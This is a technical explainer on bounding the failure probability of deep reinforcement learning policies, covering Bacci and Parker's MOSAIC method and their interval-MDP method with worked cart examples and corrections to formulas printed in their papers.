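# Bounding the failure probability of deep reinforcement learning policies with interval MDPs

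## The question to be answered and the models it needs

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to earn more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, the trained controller, called the policy, is a neural network that takes the current state of the system (such as the position and speed of a cart) as input and whose output determines the next action. Such policies have solved many difficult control problems, but engineers hesitate to use them in cars or other machinery that can hurt people, because a high average reward in training is weak evidence about rare failures.

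Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing for them. When a system involves chance, it is usually impossible to prove that nothing will ever go wrong, because motors can stick and a policy that chooses its actions at random will sometimes choose a bad one. It may still be possible to prove that the probability of failure is at most a certain value. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, at the University of Birmingham, developed two methods for computing such a bound.

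*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced MOSAIC, a method for deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state, running on hardware that does not always carry out that action. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), added a method for probabilistic policies, which give each action a probability and then draw one. Bacci and Parker published this second method in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2022. The thesis also contains 2021 work with Mirco Giacobbe on proving policies safe for unlimited time. That work gives yes-or-no answers, while the other two methods are probabilistic and cover a fixed number of steps.

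### What goes in and what comes out

The user of either method supplies a trained policy, a model of the environment, a region of possible start states, a region of failure states, a horizon of k time steps and a tolerated probability of failure. A state is a list of real numbers. For a cart with a pole hinged on top, these are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Failure might mean that the pole is more than 12 degrees from upright, the limit Bacci set in one version of that task. The actions form a finite list, such as push left and push right. The environment model is a function E that takes a state s and an action a and returns the state E(s, a) one time step later. Both methods assume that the user knows E and that E is deterministic. The randomness comes from actions that misfire in the 2020 work and from the policy choosing actions at random in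 the 2022 work.

The analysis gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps, which holds for every start state in the region. If the bound is below the tolerated probability, the whole region meets the requirement. Otherwise, the user can divide the region and compute a bound for each part, which may show that some parts meet the requirement and leave others undecided.

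No number of simulation runs can bound the failure probability for every start state in a region. A thousand runs from one start state without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability from that state is below about 0.3%. They give no evidence about a neighboring state, where a deterministic policy may choose a different action. Drawing a new start state for each run bounds only the average failure probability over the region, which can be far below the worst case. If failure is certain from a thousandth of the region and impossible from the rest, the average is 0.001 and the worst case is 1.

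Both methods therefore analyse the network itself and depend on its form. Each hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies the function max(0, x), known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), to every entry. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per action. A deterministic policy takes the action with the highest score. A probabilistic policy converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum, so that scores of 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Because a ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, the scores are piecewise linear functions of the state, a property that many verification algorithms exploit. Softmax is not linear and needs separate treatment. It also never returns exactly zero, so a probabilistic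 policy gives every action some chance in every state.

### The exact model and the quantity sought

Policy and environment together form a discrete-time Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The process consists of a set S of states, here a continuum; a set S₀ of start states; the probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step, for each pair of states; and a label marking the failure states. Bacci and Parker also require that each state have finitely many possible successors, whose probabilities sum to 1. For a probabilistic policy, P(s, s′) is the total probability of the actions a for which E(s, a) = s′.

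Write F(s, k) for the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from s. Three rules determine it:

- F(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure state.
- F(s, 0) = 0 if s is not a failure state.
- In every other case, F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) × F(s′, k − 1), with the sum running over the successors s′ of s.

If each step has a 0.1 chance of failure until failure occurs, F is 0.1 over one step and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 over two.

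The verification problem asks for the worst case over the start region:

p⁺ = sup { F(s, k) : s ∈ S₀ }

The supremum is the smallest number that no start state's failure probability exceeds. It replaces the maximum because the probabilities for an infinite set of start states may approach a worst value without reaching it. Bacci poses the same problem for deterministic and probabilistic policies.

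Both methods compute a sound bound on p⁺, meaning a number that is never below it, rather than p⁺ itself. The number 1 is always a sound bound, so a bound's usefulness depends on its tightness, or how close it is to p⁺. A bound can show that a region is safe but not that it is unsafe. Suppose the user tolerates a failure probability of 0.05 and p⁺ is 0.03. A bound of 0.04 certifies the region, but a bound of 0.12 leaves the question open, because the user cannot tell whether the policy is dangerous or the bound is loose. Bacci calls this incompleteness and accepts it in order to handle continuous regions. The guarantee also applies only to the model. If E leaves out friction that the real cart has, the bound may not hold for the cart.

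### From single states to regions

The three rules are enough for a single start state. With two successors per state and a horizon of 20, there are at most about a million paths, and a computer can sum their probabilities directly. Bacci remarks that any finite number of start states would make the problem much easier for this reason. But a region of real numbers contains infinitely many start states. Covering it with a fine grid leaves gaps between the grid points and also takes a long time. When Bacci enumerated states to three decimal places for comparison, horizons beyond six steps needed more than five hours.

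The methods use abstraction, treating a whole region of states as one abstract state. For each region, they compute a successor region that contains every state the environment model could produce from it, and possibly some that no real run reaches. With finitely many regions and a finite horizon, the calculation becomes finite.

The policy chooses one action in each state, but when states are grouped into a region, it may push left from some of them and right from others. The finite model must then include both actions as options for that region, and the calculation must allow for the worse one.

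A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with such options. It has a finite set of states, and each state s has a finite set of choices j, each of which fixes a probability distribution P(s, j, ·) over successors. Here the choices represent uncertainty about where in the region the system is, rather than a decision-maker's actions as in most applications. Bacci and Parker label them with integers to distinguish them from the controller's actions. A strategy is a rule for making these choices, and the goal is to find the highest failure probability that any strategy achieves. To compute this probability, the third rule above must take the maximum over j of Σ P(s, j, s′) × F(s′, k − 1).

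The result is sound because every real state in a region falls under one of the region's choices, its successors fall inside the successor regions, and a region counts as failed if even one of its states is a failure state. Grouping states this way can also push the bound above the true failure probability. For example, the maximum at the second step may come from a choice that applies only in a part of the successor region that no state from the first region reaches.

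### Why the second method needs intervals

An ordinary MDP is enough for the 2020 problem because the user fixes the fault probabilities in advance. If an action fails to execute with probability 0.1, that probability is the same everywhere. Once a region has been split into parts with one action each, every choice has exact probabilities.

A probabilistic policy has no such constants. Its probability of pushing left might be 0.62 in one corner of a region and 0.71 in another, with every value in between. Splitting the region into finitely many parts narrows the range in each part but generally does not reduce it to a single value. Bacci and Parker's second method therefore keeps a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability across the region, and the finite model becomes an interval MDP (IMDP).

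An IMDP has the same states and choices as an MDP, but each transition has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single probability. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, call a distribution feasible if each probability lies within its interval and the probabilities sum to 1. A feasible distribution exists whenever the lower limits sum to at most 1 and the upper limits sum to at least 1. The idea goes back to Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), who suggested in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* that intervals could be used to group states with different transition probabilities, which is how Bacci and Parker use them.

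A query on an IMDP must specify how to select both the strategy and the feasible probabilities. In PRISM, the model-checking software on which both methods build, the user writes "min" or "max" for each, with the strategy first. The PRISM manual page *Uncertain Models* explains that "maxmin" gives the best strategy under the least favourable probabilities, while "maxmax" gives the highest value over all strategies and probabilities. A bound on failure needs "maxmax". Mathiesen and colleagues call a maximum over the probabilities "optimistic", which fits when the target is a goal, but the same calculation is cautious when the target is a crash.

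### One step of the worst-case calculation

The standard procedure is robust value iteration. It follows the k-step recursion, but at each step it first selects the feasible distribution that makes the weighted sum largest.

Consider an abstract state with a single choice and two successors. The first is a failure state, so its value is 1, and the probability of reaching it lies in [0.1, 0.3]. The second has a failure value of 0.2 over the remaining steps, and the probability of reaching it lies in [0.6, 0.95]. Multiplying each value by the upper limit of its probability and adding the results would give 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.49. This is a valid upper bound, but it is higher than necessary because the two upper limits sum to 1.25 and no distribution can use both.

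Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set out an efficient way to find the right distribution. Start every successor at its lower limit, here 0.1 and 0.6, which leaves 0.3 of probability to hand out. Sort the successors by value, highest first when the aim is a maximum. The failure state comes first and has room for 0.2, which takes it to its limit of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to the second successor, which ends at 0.7. The value of the abstract state is therefore

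0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

Reversing the order gives the minimum. The second successor's probability can rise by 0.35, more than the 0.3 available, so the full 0.3 goes to it and its probability becomes 0.9. The failure state stays at 0.1, and the value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. In Bacci and Parker's setting, 0.44 is a guaranteed upper bound on the true failure probability, but 0.28 is not a guaranteed lower bound, because a region counts as failed even when only part of it is.

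When a state has several choices, the procedure repeats this for each and keeps the largest result. It can treat each pair of state and choice separately because the intervals for one pair don't constrain those for another. It may also select a different distribution each time the same abstract state recurs. An abstraction requires this because a run that passes through a region twice will usually be at two different points in it, with different action probabilities.

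The ranking of successors can change as their values are updated. In an early version of the algorithm, Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore ranked states by their current estimates, performed one round of updates, and ranked them again. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still builds on a local choice of probabilities within the intervals at each update. Each step requires little enough computation to make large models practical. Mathiesen and colleagues timed a 200-step query on 35 IMDPs, the largest of which had tens of millions of transitions. On that model, PRISM took 1,235 seconds and their own program, running on a graphics processor, took 30 seconds.

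After k rounds, each abstract state has a value, and the bound is the largest value among the states that cover the start region.

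## Verifying a deterministic policy whose actions may misfire

MOSAIC ("model safe intelligent control") bounds the failure probability of a deterministic policy when the hardware sometimes executes something other than the action the policy chose. The user describes the possible faults in advance. The method splits regions of states into parts where the network picks a single action, follows each part through the environment model for k steps, and passes the resulting MDP to PRISM.

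### The fault model

Bacci and Parker represent faults by a function f that gives, for each action a, a probability distribution over sequences of actions. When the policy chooses a, the hardware executes the sequence w with probability f(a)(w). A sequence can be empty, which means that nothing executes, or it can contain several actions, but all of them fall within one time step. Two kinds of fault serve as examples:

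- **Dropped action:** nothing executes with probability p, and a executes normally with probability 1 − p.
- **Sticky action:** a executes twice with probability p, and once with probability 1 − p.

The environment model E applies a sequence of actions one at a time. A sticky action a taken in state s therefore leads to E(s, a) with probability 1 − p and to E(E(s, a), a) with probability p. A dropped action leaves the system in s.

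A user should check whether these definitions fit the physical system. E already covers a full time step of motion, so a double execution moves the system through two steps while the horizon counts only one. A dropped action freezes the system for a step, although a real pole would keep falling. If the actions include "no push", having it execute with probability p is a more faithful model of a motor that cuts out.

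The term "sticky" comes from work on Atari games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, used it for a fault in which the environment repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. The next state then depends on the previous action as well as on s, so a verifier would have to include the previous action in the state. Bacci and Parker's version doesn't require this because it depends only on the current action.

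### Finding where the network picks each action

An abstract state in MOSAIC is a box with one interval for each state variable. Before building the MDP, the method has to find the parts of each box where the network picks a single action.

For each action a, Bacci and Parker add an "action layer" to the end of the network. Its single output is negative where the network picks a and positive where it picks another action. With two actions, the layer subtracts the score of a from the score of the other action. With more, it can take the largest of these differences. The construction comes from Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* showed that extra layers can express any combination of linear conditions on a network's output, so that verification requires checking only the sign of one number.

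The next task is to bound that number over a whole box. Computing its exact range is very expensive in the worst case, because each ReLU unit can be in one of two phases (outputting zero or passing its input on) and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. MOSAIC instead uses a linear relaxation from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose that a unit's input x lies between l and u for every state in the box. If u is negative, the output y is always 0, and if l is positive, y always equals x. If the sign of x can vary, the relaxation replaces the ReLU function with three linear constraints:

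y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

Together, these constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU function between l and u. For l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. When every unit is described this way, linear programming can find a lower bound (LB) and an upper bound (UB) on the action layer's output. The true output lies between these bounds for every state in the box, because the network's real values satisfy all the constraints.

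The two bounds lead to one of three outcomes:

- If UB < 0, the network picks a everywhere in the box.
- If LB > 0, the network never picks a in the box.
- Otherwise the box is undecided, and the method splits it in two and computes new bounds for each half.

Splitting a box helps even when the network behaves the same way throughout it but the relaxation is too loose to show this. In a smaller box, the inputs to each unit vary less. If a unit's input range shrinks from [−1, 3] to [−0.5, 1], the relaxation's largest error falls from 0.75 to about 0.33, and if the range shrinks to [0.5, 2], the error disappears.

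This procedure is a form of branch and bound, a standard optimisation technique that repeatedly splits a domain and discards pieces that cannot contain the optimum. Bunel and colleagues used it to check whether a property holds throughout a domain, so their search could stop at the first counterexample. Because MOSAIC has to classify every piece, it keeps no record of the best value found so far.

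A box that crosses the boundary between two actions usually leaves some undecided pieces however often the method splits it, because the splits rarely fall exactly on the boundary. Bacci and Parker stop splitting at a chosen precision, but their pseudocode omits this cutoff and doesn't specify how to handle the remaining pieces. To keep the bound sound, the MDP must include every action the network might pick in such a piece.

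Bacci requires the parts of a box to be disjoint, arguing that overlaps would make the MDP's probabilities incorrect and create unnecessary successors. The second reason is more convincing, because the upper bound would still be sound with overlaps. An overlap adds a choice to the MDP, which can raise the maximum failure probability but cannot lower it.

### From boxes to an MDP

Once a part has a single action, the method computes where each possible action sequence takes it. Interval arithmetic does this by applying every operation in E to intervals instead of numbers. If x lies in [0, 1] and v lies in [2, 3], then x + v lies in [2, 4]. Bacci and Parker describe the calculation as moving the corners of the box, which is enough when the result always rises or always falls with each variable. It isn't enough for a function such as cosine, which is about 0.995 at both ends of the interval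 [−0.1, 0.1] but reaches 1 in the middle. Interval arithmetic has a rule for such cases, and the method can handle any environment whose equations use only operations that have such rules.

The construction starts with boxes that cover the start region. Each part of a box becomes one choice in the MDP. Each action sequence that the fault model allows becomes a transition, with probability f(a)(w), from that choice to a successor box. The method repeats this for the successor boxes and stops after k steps, or earlier on any branch where a box touches the failure region.

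The number of boxes can grow exponentially. If every box has two parts and every action has two possible outcomes, each box has four successors, and a single start box can lead to 4⁷ = 16,384 boxes at the seventh step alone. To reduce the work, MOSAIC stores boxes in an R*-tree, a data structure for finding overlapping rectangles quickly. When a new box overlaps an area where MOSAIC has already determined the network's actions, it analyzes only the rest of the box.

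Bacci and Parker turn the earlier argument for soundness into a proof by induction on the number of steps. If the bound holds for k − 1 steps, it also holds for k, because one of the box's choices has the same outcome probabilities as the real state and leads to boxes that contain that state's successors.

PRISM then computes the highest probability, over all strategies, of reaching a state labelled "fail" within the horizon. For a horizon of seven steps, the query is Pmax=? [ F<=7 "fail" ], in the notation of PRISM's *The P operator*.

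### A one-step example

A cart moves on a track with position x and velocity v. In one time step, x increases by v. A push to the right adds 1 to v, and a push to the left subtracts 1. The policy pushes right when x ≤ 0 and left when x > 0. The cart fails if x exceeds 2.5. Every action is sticky with probability 0.2. The horizon is one step, and the start box has x between −1 and 1 and v between 0 and 1.

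Suppose that the network's score for "left" is x and its score for "right" is −x. The action layer for "right" then outputs x − (−x) = 2x, which ranges from −2 to 2 over the box, so the box is undecided. Splitting it halfway along its longer side, at x = 0, happens to separate the two actions exactly. Interval arithmetic gives these successors:

| Part of the box | Action | After one execution (probability 0.8) | After two executions (probability 0.2) | Failure value |
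|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 0 | right | x from −1 to 1, v from 1 to 2 | x from 0 to 3, v from 2 to 3 | 0.2 |
| x from 0 to 1 | left | x from 0 to 2, v from −1 to 0 | x from −1 to 2, v from −2 to −1 | 0 |

Only a double push to the right produces a box that extends beyond 2.5. That box counts as failed, so the first row has the value 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The bound for the whole start box is 0.2, the larger of 0.2 and 0.

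Here the bound equals the true worst case. A cart that starts at x = 0 with v = 1 reaches x = 3 after a double push. But the same bound applies to a cart that starts at x = −1 with v = 0, which gets no further than x = 0 and cannot fail within the step. The successor boxes also contain states that no run reaches. For example, the box for a single push to the right includes x = 1 with v = 1, but a cart can have v = 1 after that push only if it started with v = 0, and then its position is still at most 0.

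### Refining the start region

If the tolerated failure probability in this example is 0.05, the start box does not pass, because its bound is 0.2. Refinement splits a start box whose bound is too high, rebuilds the part of the MDP reachable from it, and solves that part again. Splitting the example's start box at v = 0.5 gives a slower half and a faster half. In the slower half, even a double push to the right ends at x = 2 or less, so the bound is 0 and that half passes. The faster half keeps the bound of 0.2.

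Bacci and Parker repeat this until every start box passes or the remaining boxes are smaller than a chosen size. The size limit is necessary because a box can never pass if it contains a state whose true failure probability exceeds the tolerated one. The method splits only start boxes, but smaller start boxes lead to smaller boxes at later steps, which reduces the error along the whole branch.

### Experiments on a pendulum and a cartpole

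Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard reinforcement learning problems. In the pendulum task, the policy pushes a pivoting pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. The motor is too weak to recover the pole once it has tilted too far. The cartpole task uses the cart and hinged pole described earlier. In both tasks, each action was sticky with probability 0.2, which Bacci considers a reasonable model of old, malfunctioning actuators.

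Each policy network had three layers of 64 units and an output layer with one score per action. Bacci and Parker trained the networks with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), which learns to predict the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Training ran for 6,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps and included the sticky faults, so the policies could learn to cope with them. The verification ran on a four-core desktop computer with 64 GB of memory.

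| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Longest horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| MDP states, up to about | 160,000, rising to 225,000 after 50 refinement steps | 75,000 |
| Approximate time | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, Bacci and Parker plotted the results as a heatmap, with angle and angular velocity on the axes and colour showing the bound for each start box. The bound was zero on the right-hand side of the map, so no pattern of double executions can make the modelled pendulum fail within seven steps from those start states, even though the probability of at least one double execution in that time is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 0.79. A user could therefore accept those start states whatever failure probability they tolerate.

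The border between the safe and unsafe areas slopes, which Bacci attributes to the policy's tendency to push left and keep the pole tilted slightly to the right. After 50 refinement steps, the bounds fell in many boxes and new safe areas appeared. The policy had not changed, so these areas were already safe, but the first abstraction was too coarse to show it. Some areas that still had high bounds may also be safe. Lower bounds could settle this, but Bacci and Parker left them to future work.

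The cartpole's start region has four variables and does not fit on a flat map, so the results also include a histogram showing how much of the region's volume had each bound. Adding up the volume with bounds below a tolerated probability gives the share of the start region that the method certifies. This share equals the chance of starting in a certified state only if all start states are equally likely. Most of the volume had bounds near zero, but Bacci reports a few boxes with bounds as high as 0.33. If the tolerated probability were 0.05, the user would have to refine those boxes further or keep the cart from starting there.

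Both results apply only over a short horizon. Pendulum runs with more than seven steps timed out, which Bacci attributes to exponential growth in the number of states. Seven steps of cartpole last 0.14 seconds at Gym's standard setting of 0.02 seconds per step.

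## Verifying a policy that chooses actions at random

If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, an opponent may learn to predict it, and a policy that observes only part of its surroundings may repeat one mistake in every situation that looks the same to it. Choosing actions at random can help with both problems. The 2022 method of Bacci and Parker bounds the failure probability of policies that choose actions this way. It does not include actuator faults, although a user could add the 2020 fault model.

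Because a probabilistic policy has no regions with a single action, the method cannot divide abstract states as MOSAIC does. Instead, it divides them into pieces where the probability of each action varies little:

1. The user chooses a shape for the abstract states and a threshold φ, and covers the start region with abstract states of that shape.
2. For each abstract state, the method computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every action.
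3. If the gap between the two bounds exceeds φ for any action, the method splits the abstract state and returns to step 2 for each piece.
4. For each piece that passes and each action, the method computes a successor abstract state.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the successors until it has covered k time steps.
6. PRISM solves the resulting IMDP for the highest failure probability.

### The shape of an abstract state

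MOSAIC's boxes cannot represent relations between variables. In the cart example, the box for a single push to the right included the state x = 1, v = 1, which no cart could reach. The 2022 method can exclude such states because its abstract states are template polyhedra, convex regions whose faces may point only in a fixed set of directions, called the template.

Each direction δ is a list of weights, one per state variable, and requires the weighted sum of the variables to be at most some constant. To enclose a set of states, the method sets each constant to the largest value of the weighted sum in the set. For a state with two variables x and v, the template for rectangles contains x, −x, v and −v. The template for octagons adds the four diagonals x + v, x − v, −x + v and −x − v.

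In the cart example, a push to the right moves a cart with x between −1 and 0 and v between 0 and 1 to position x + v and changes its velocity to v + 1. The new position minus the new velocity is x − 1, which is at most −1. An octagon includes this limit as a constraint, so it excludes the state with position 1 and velocity 1, where the difference is 0.

The user can also design a template for a particular policy. Bacci sampled the part of the state space where the policy was expected to operate and chose slopes that follow the boundaries between areas where the policy behaves differently. Every template must bound every variable so that the method can later cut a polyhedron along any of its directions.

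### Bounding the scores

To bound the action probabilities, the 2022 method first finds the range of each action's score over the abstract state. It encodes the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), whereas MOSAIC used a linear relaxation. A MILP is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

For each ReLU unit, with input x and output y, the encoding adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

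0 ≤ y − x ≤ M × d

0 ≤ y ≤ M × (1 − d)

If d = 0, the first line forces y to equal x, and the second requires y to be non-negative. If d = 1, the second line forces y to be 0, and the first requires x to lie between −M and 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the two phases of a ReLU unit.

M must be at least as large as the highest value any neuron can take and the furthest any unit's input can fall below zero. Bacci and Parker describe M as an upper bound on the neurons' values, which covers only the first requirement. If M is 3 and some state gives a unit the input −5, neither value of d satisfies the constraints. The program then excludes that state, and the computed range may be too narrow.

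The constraints that define the template polyhedron are also linear, so they go into the same program. Maximising and minimising each action's score gives its upper and lower limits, so a policy with m actions needs 2m programs for each abstract state. Solving these programs exactly can take exponential time in the worst case, which the relaxation avoids. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 variables that must be 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, although solvers can usually rule out most of them in large groups.

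### From scores to probabilities

A MILP cannot contain softmax, which is not linear, so the method computes the probability bounds from the score limits afterwards. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e to the power of the action's own score shows how to do this. With scores z₁, …, zₘ, the probability of action 1 is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(zᵢ − z₁)), with the sum running over the other actions i.

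The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's score and falls as any other action's score rises. Its upper bound therefore uses the action's highest score and the other actions' lowest scores, and its lower bound uses the reverse. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses these bounds as the starting point for more elaborate ones.

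Bacci and Parker's paper and Bacci's thesis both print a different formula. For the upper bound, it uses the action's highest score but replaces each other action's lowest score l with 1 − l. This formula is unsound. Suppose that action 1 has scores between 1 and 2 and action 2 has scores between 0 and 1. The printed formula applies softmax to the scores 2 and 1 − 0 = 1 and gives action 1 an upper bound of 0.731. But in a state where the scores are 2 and 0, the probability of action 1 is 0.881.

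Subtracting from 1 would make sense for probabilities, because with two actions the upper bound for one is 1 minus the lower bound for the other. It is invalid for scores, which have no fixed total. In a two-action policy, the printed upper bound is too low when the other action's lowest score is below 0.5 and unnecessarily high when it is above 0.5.

The formula may be a misprint. Bacci and Parker write that the lower bound works "analogously", and applying the same substitution there gives 0.731 for all four bounds in this example. Both actions would then have a probability of exactly 0.731, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1. The correct intervals are [0.5, 0.881] for action 1 and [0.119, 0.5] for action 2. It is unclear whether the public code, SafeDRL, uses the printed formula or the correct one. If it uses the printed one, their reported failure bounds may be too low.

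Even the correct formula can give intervals that are much too wide, because it treats the scores as if they varied independently. Suppose two actions have equal scores in every state, and this shared score ranges from 0 to 1. Each action then always has probability 0.5, but the formula gives the interval [0.27, 0.73] because it combines a score of 1 for one action with a score of 0 for the other, even though these scores never occur together.

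Wei and colleagues note that bounds on the differences between scores may be tighter than those computed from each score's separate limits. In this example the difference is always 0, which gives a probability of exactly 0.5. A MILP can bound a difference directly, because the difference of two scores is also a linear expression. For two actions, this takes two programs instead of four and gives the exact range of probabilities. Three actions need six programs, two for each pair, which is the same number as before. Bacci and Parker's test policies all had two or three actions, so bounding differences would not have required more programs.

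### Splitting until the probabilities are nearly constant

The probability spread of an abstract state is the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on any one action's probability. The method splits the abstract state until every piece has a spread of at most φ. Unlike in MOSAIC, every sufficiently small piece meets this limit, because the network's scores, and therefore its probabilities, change continuously with the state.

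Solving 2m MILPs for every candidate piece would be slow, so the method first runs the network on 1,000 random points in the piece. The range of probabilities among these points can't be wider than the true range, so if it exceeds φ, the method splits the piece without solving the MILPs. Otherwise, the method solves the MILPs and accepts the piece only if the computed range is at most φ.

The sampled points also determine where to cut. The method selects the action whose probability varies most among them and considers each direction of the template in turn. It sorts the points along that direction and tries every position for a cut, labelling the points before the cut 1 and those after it 0. It then measures how well these labels match the action's probabilities, using the binary cross-entropy:

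H = −(1/n) Σ [Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of points, Yᵢ is the label of point i and pᵢ is the action's probability at that point. H is low when the probabilities are high before the cut and low after it. The method uses the cut direction and position with the lowest H.

Bacci rescales the sampled probabilities to run from 0 to 1 before this calculation, because otherwise the best cut may not separate the points. Suppose four points in order along a direction have probabilities 0.9, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.6. All are above 0.5, so labelling any point 1 gives a lower H than labelling it 0, and the best cut comes after the last point. Rescaling changes the values to 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0. A cut in the middle then gives H ≈ 0.09, while a cut one point earlier or later gives about 0.49.

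If most of the sampled probabilities are nearly the same, the few different ones have little influence on H. The method therefore groups the probabilities into bins and uses the number of points in each bin to set their weights, so that rare values have more influence. The best cut may also fall close to the edge of the piece, which adds an abstract state while barely shrinking the rest. To prevent this, the method sets a minimum cut size relative to the width of the piece in the chosen direction.

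The sampling cannot make the final bound unsound, because the two parts of a split piece always cover the whole piece, wherever the cut falls, and no piece is accepted without the MILP check. An unlucky sample can only lead to a poor cut and more pieces than necessary.

The threshold φ limits the width of the probability range at each step, but the uncertainty builds up along a path. If the width at every step is below φ, the width for a path of k steps is at most k × φ. Bacci states that it is below φᵏ, which is incorrect. For example, if an action's probability lies between 0.8 and 0.9 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it twice lies between 0.64 and 0.81. This range has width 0.17, more than the 0.1 at each step and far more than 0.1² = 0.01.

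### Computing and merging successors

For each accepted piece and each action, the method computes a template polyhedron that contains every state the action can lead to, using a procedure from *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker). Each direction of the template defines a weighted sum of the state variables. A MILP finds the largest value of this sum over all successors of states in the piece, and that value becomes the constant for the corresponding face. If the environment's equations include nonlinear functions such as sine, the method divides the piece into small intervals, approximates the functions linearly, and uses interval arithmetic to account for the error.

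Each piece becomes one choice in the IMDP. Each of its actions becomes a transition to the corresponding successor, labelled with the interval for that action's probability. If two actions lead to the same abstract state, the method sums their lower limits and sums their upper limits.

As in MOSAIC, the number of abstract states can grow exponentially, because every piece has a successor for every action, however unlikely the action is. To slow this growth, the user can turn on a containment check. If a new abstract state lies entirely inside one already visited, the check discards the new state and redirects the transition to the larger one. It does not merge states that overlap only partly.

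Merging keeps the bound sound because the larger abstract state contains every real state in the smaller one. But the method must have followed the larger state for at least as many steps as remain for the smaller one. It ensures this by exploring all abstract states at one time step before moving to the next. Merging can loosen the bound, because the larger state may also contain real states that are more likely to fail.

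### Two steps with the cart

The cart from the previous section can show how the parts work together. The start region, the failure limit of x = 2.5, and the scores (x for "left" and −x for "right") are unchanged, but the policy now draws its action using softmax, and there are no faults. The horizon is two steps and φ is 0.5.

Over the whole start region, the probability of pushing right ranges from 0.119 at x = 1 to 0.881 at x = −1. The spread of 0.762 is above φ, so the method splits the region. Suppose that it cuts at x = 0. Each half then has a spread of 0.381 and passes:

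| Piece | Probability of "right" | Probability of "left" | Largest x after two steps, if the first push is right | Largest x after two steps, if the first push is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 0 | 0.5 to 0.881 | 0.119 to 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| x from 0 to 1 | 0.119 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.881 | 4 | 2 |

Within this horizon, the second push changes only the velocity, so the outcome depends on the first push. In both pieces, a first push to the left is safe, but one to the right leads to an abstract state from which the cart may fail. The highest feasible probability of pushing right first is 0.881 in the left-hand piece and 0.5 in the right-hand piece, so the bound on the failure probability for the start region is 0.881.

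The true worst case is 0.731. A cart at x = −1 pushes right with probability 0.881, but then gets no further than x = 2. Only carts that start to the right of x = −0.5 can fail, and their probability of pushing right is below 0.731. The bound is too high because it combines the action probability at one end of the piece with the distance reached from the other end.

With a smaller threshold, φ = 0.25, the left-hand piece no longer passes. If the method cuts it at x = −0.5, the outer part has a failure bound of 0, the inner part has a bound of 0.731, and the overall bound equals the true worst case.

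### Why the bound is sound

Bacci and Parker prove that the true failure probability from a real state is never higher than the highest failure probability in the IMDP from an abstract state containing it. In symbols, F(s, k) ≤ B(A, k) whenever s lies in A, where F(s, k) is again the true probability and B(A, k) is the highest one in the IMDP. The proof is by induction on k.

The claim holds for k = 0. It could be false only if s is a failure state, but then A also counts as failed, so both values are 1.

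Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps. If A counts as failed, B(A, k) is 1 and the claim holds. Otherwise, s lies in one of the pieces of A. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy takes action a in s, and let A′(a) be the successor abstract state for that piece and action. The policy's probabilities in s lie within the piece's intervals and sum to 1, so they form a feasible distribution. B(A, k) is the maximum over all pieces and all feasible distributions, and is therefore at least as large as the value for this piece with these probabilities:

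B(A, k) ≥ Σ π(s, a) × B(A′(a), k − 1)

The real successor E(s, a) lies in A′(a), so by assumption B(A′(a), k − 1) is at least F(E(s, a), k − 1). This gives

B(A, k) ≥ Σ π(s, a) × F(E(s, a), k − 1) = F(s, k)

which completes the proof.

The proof printed in the paper and the thesis differs from the one above in one step, which is wrong. It uses the upper limit of every interval instead of the policy's own probabilities in s. These limits need not form a distribution. In the cart example they are 0.881 and 0.5, which sum to 1.381. The resulting total is at least F(s, k), but it can exceed B(A, k), so this step doesn't show that B(A, k) is an upper bound.

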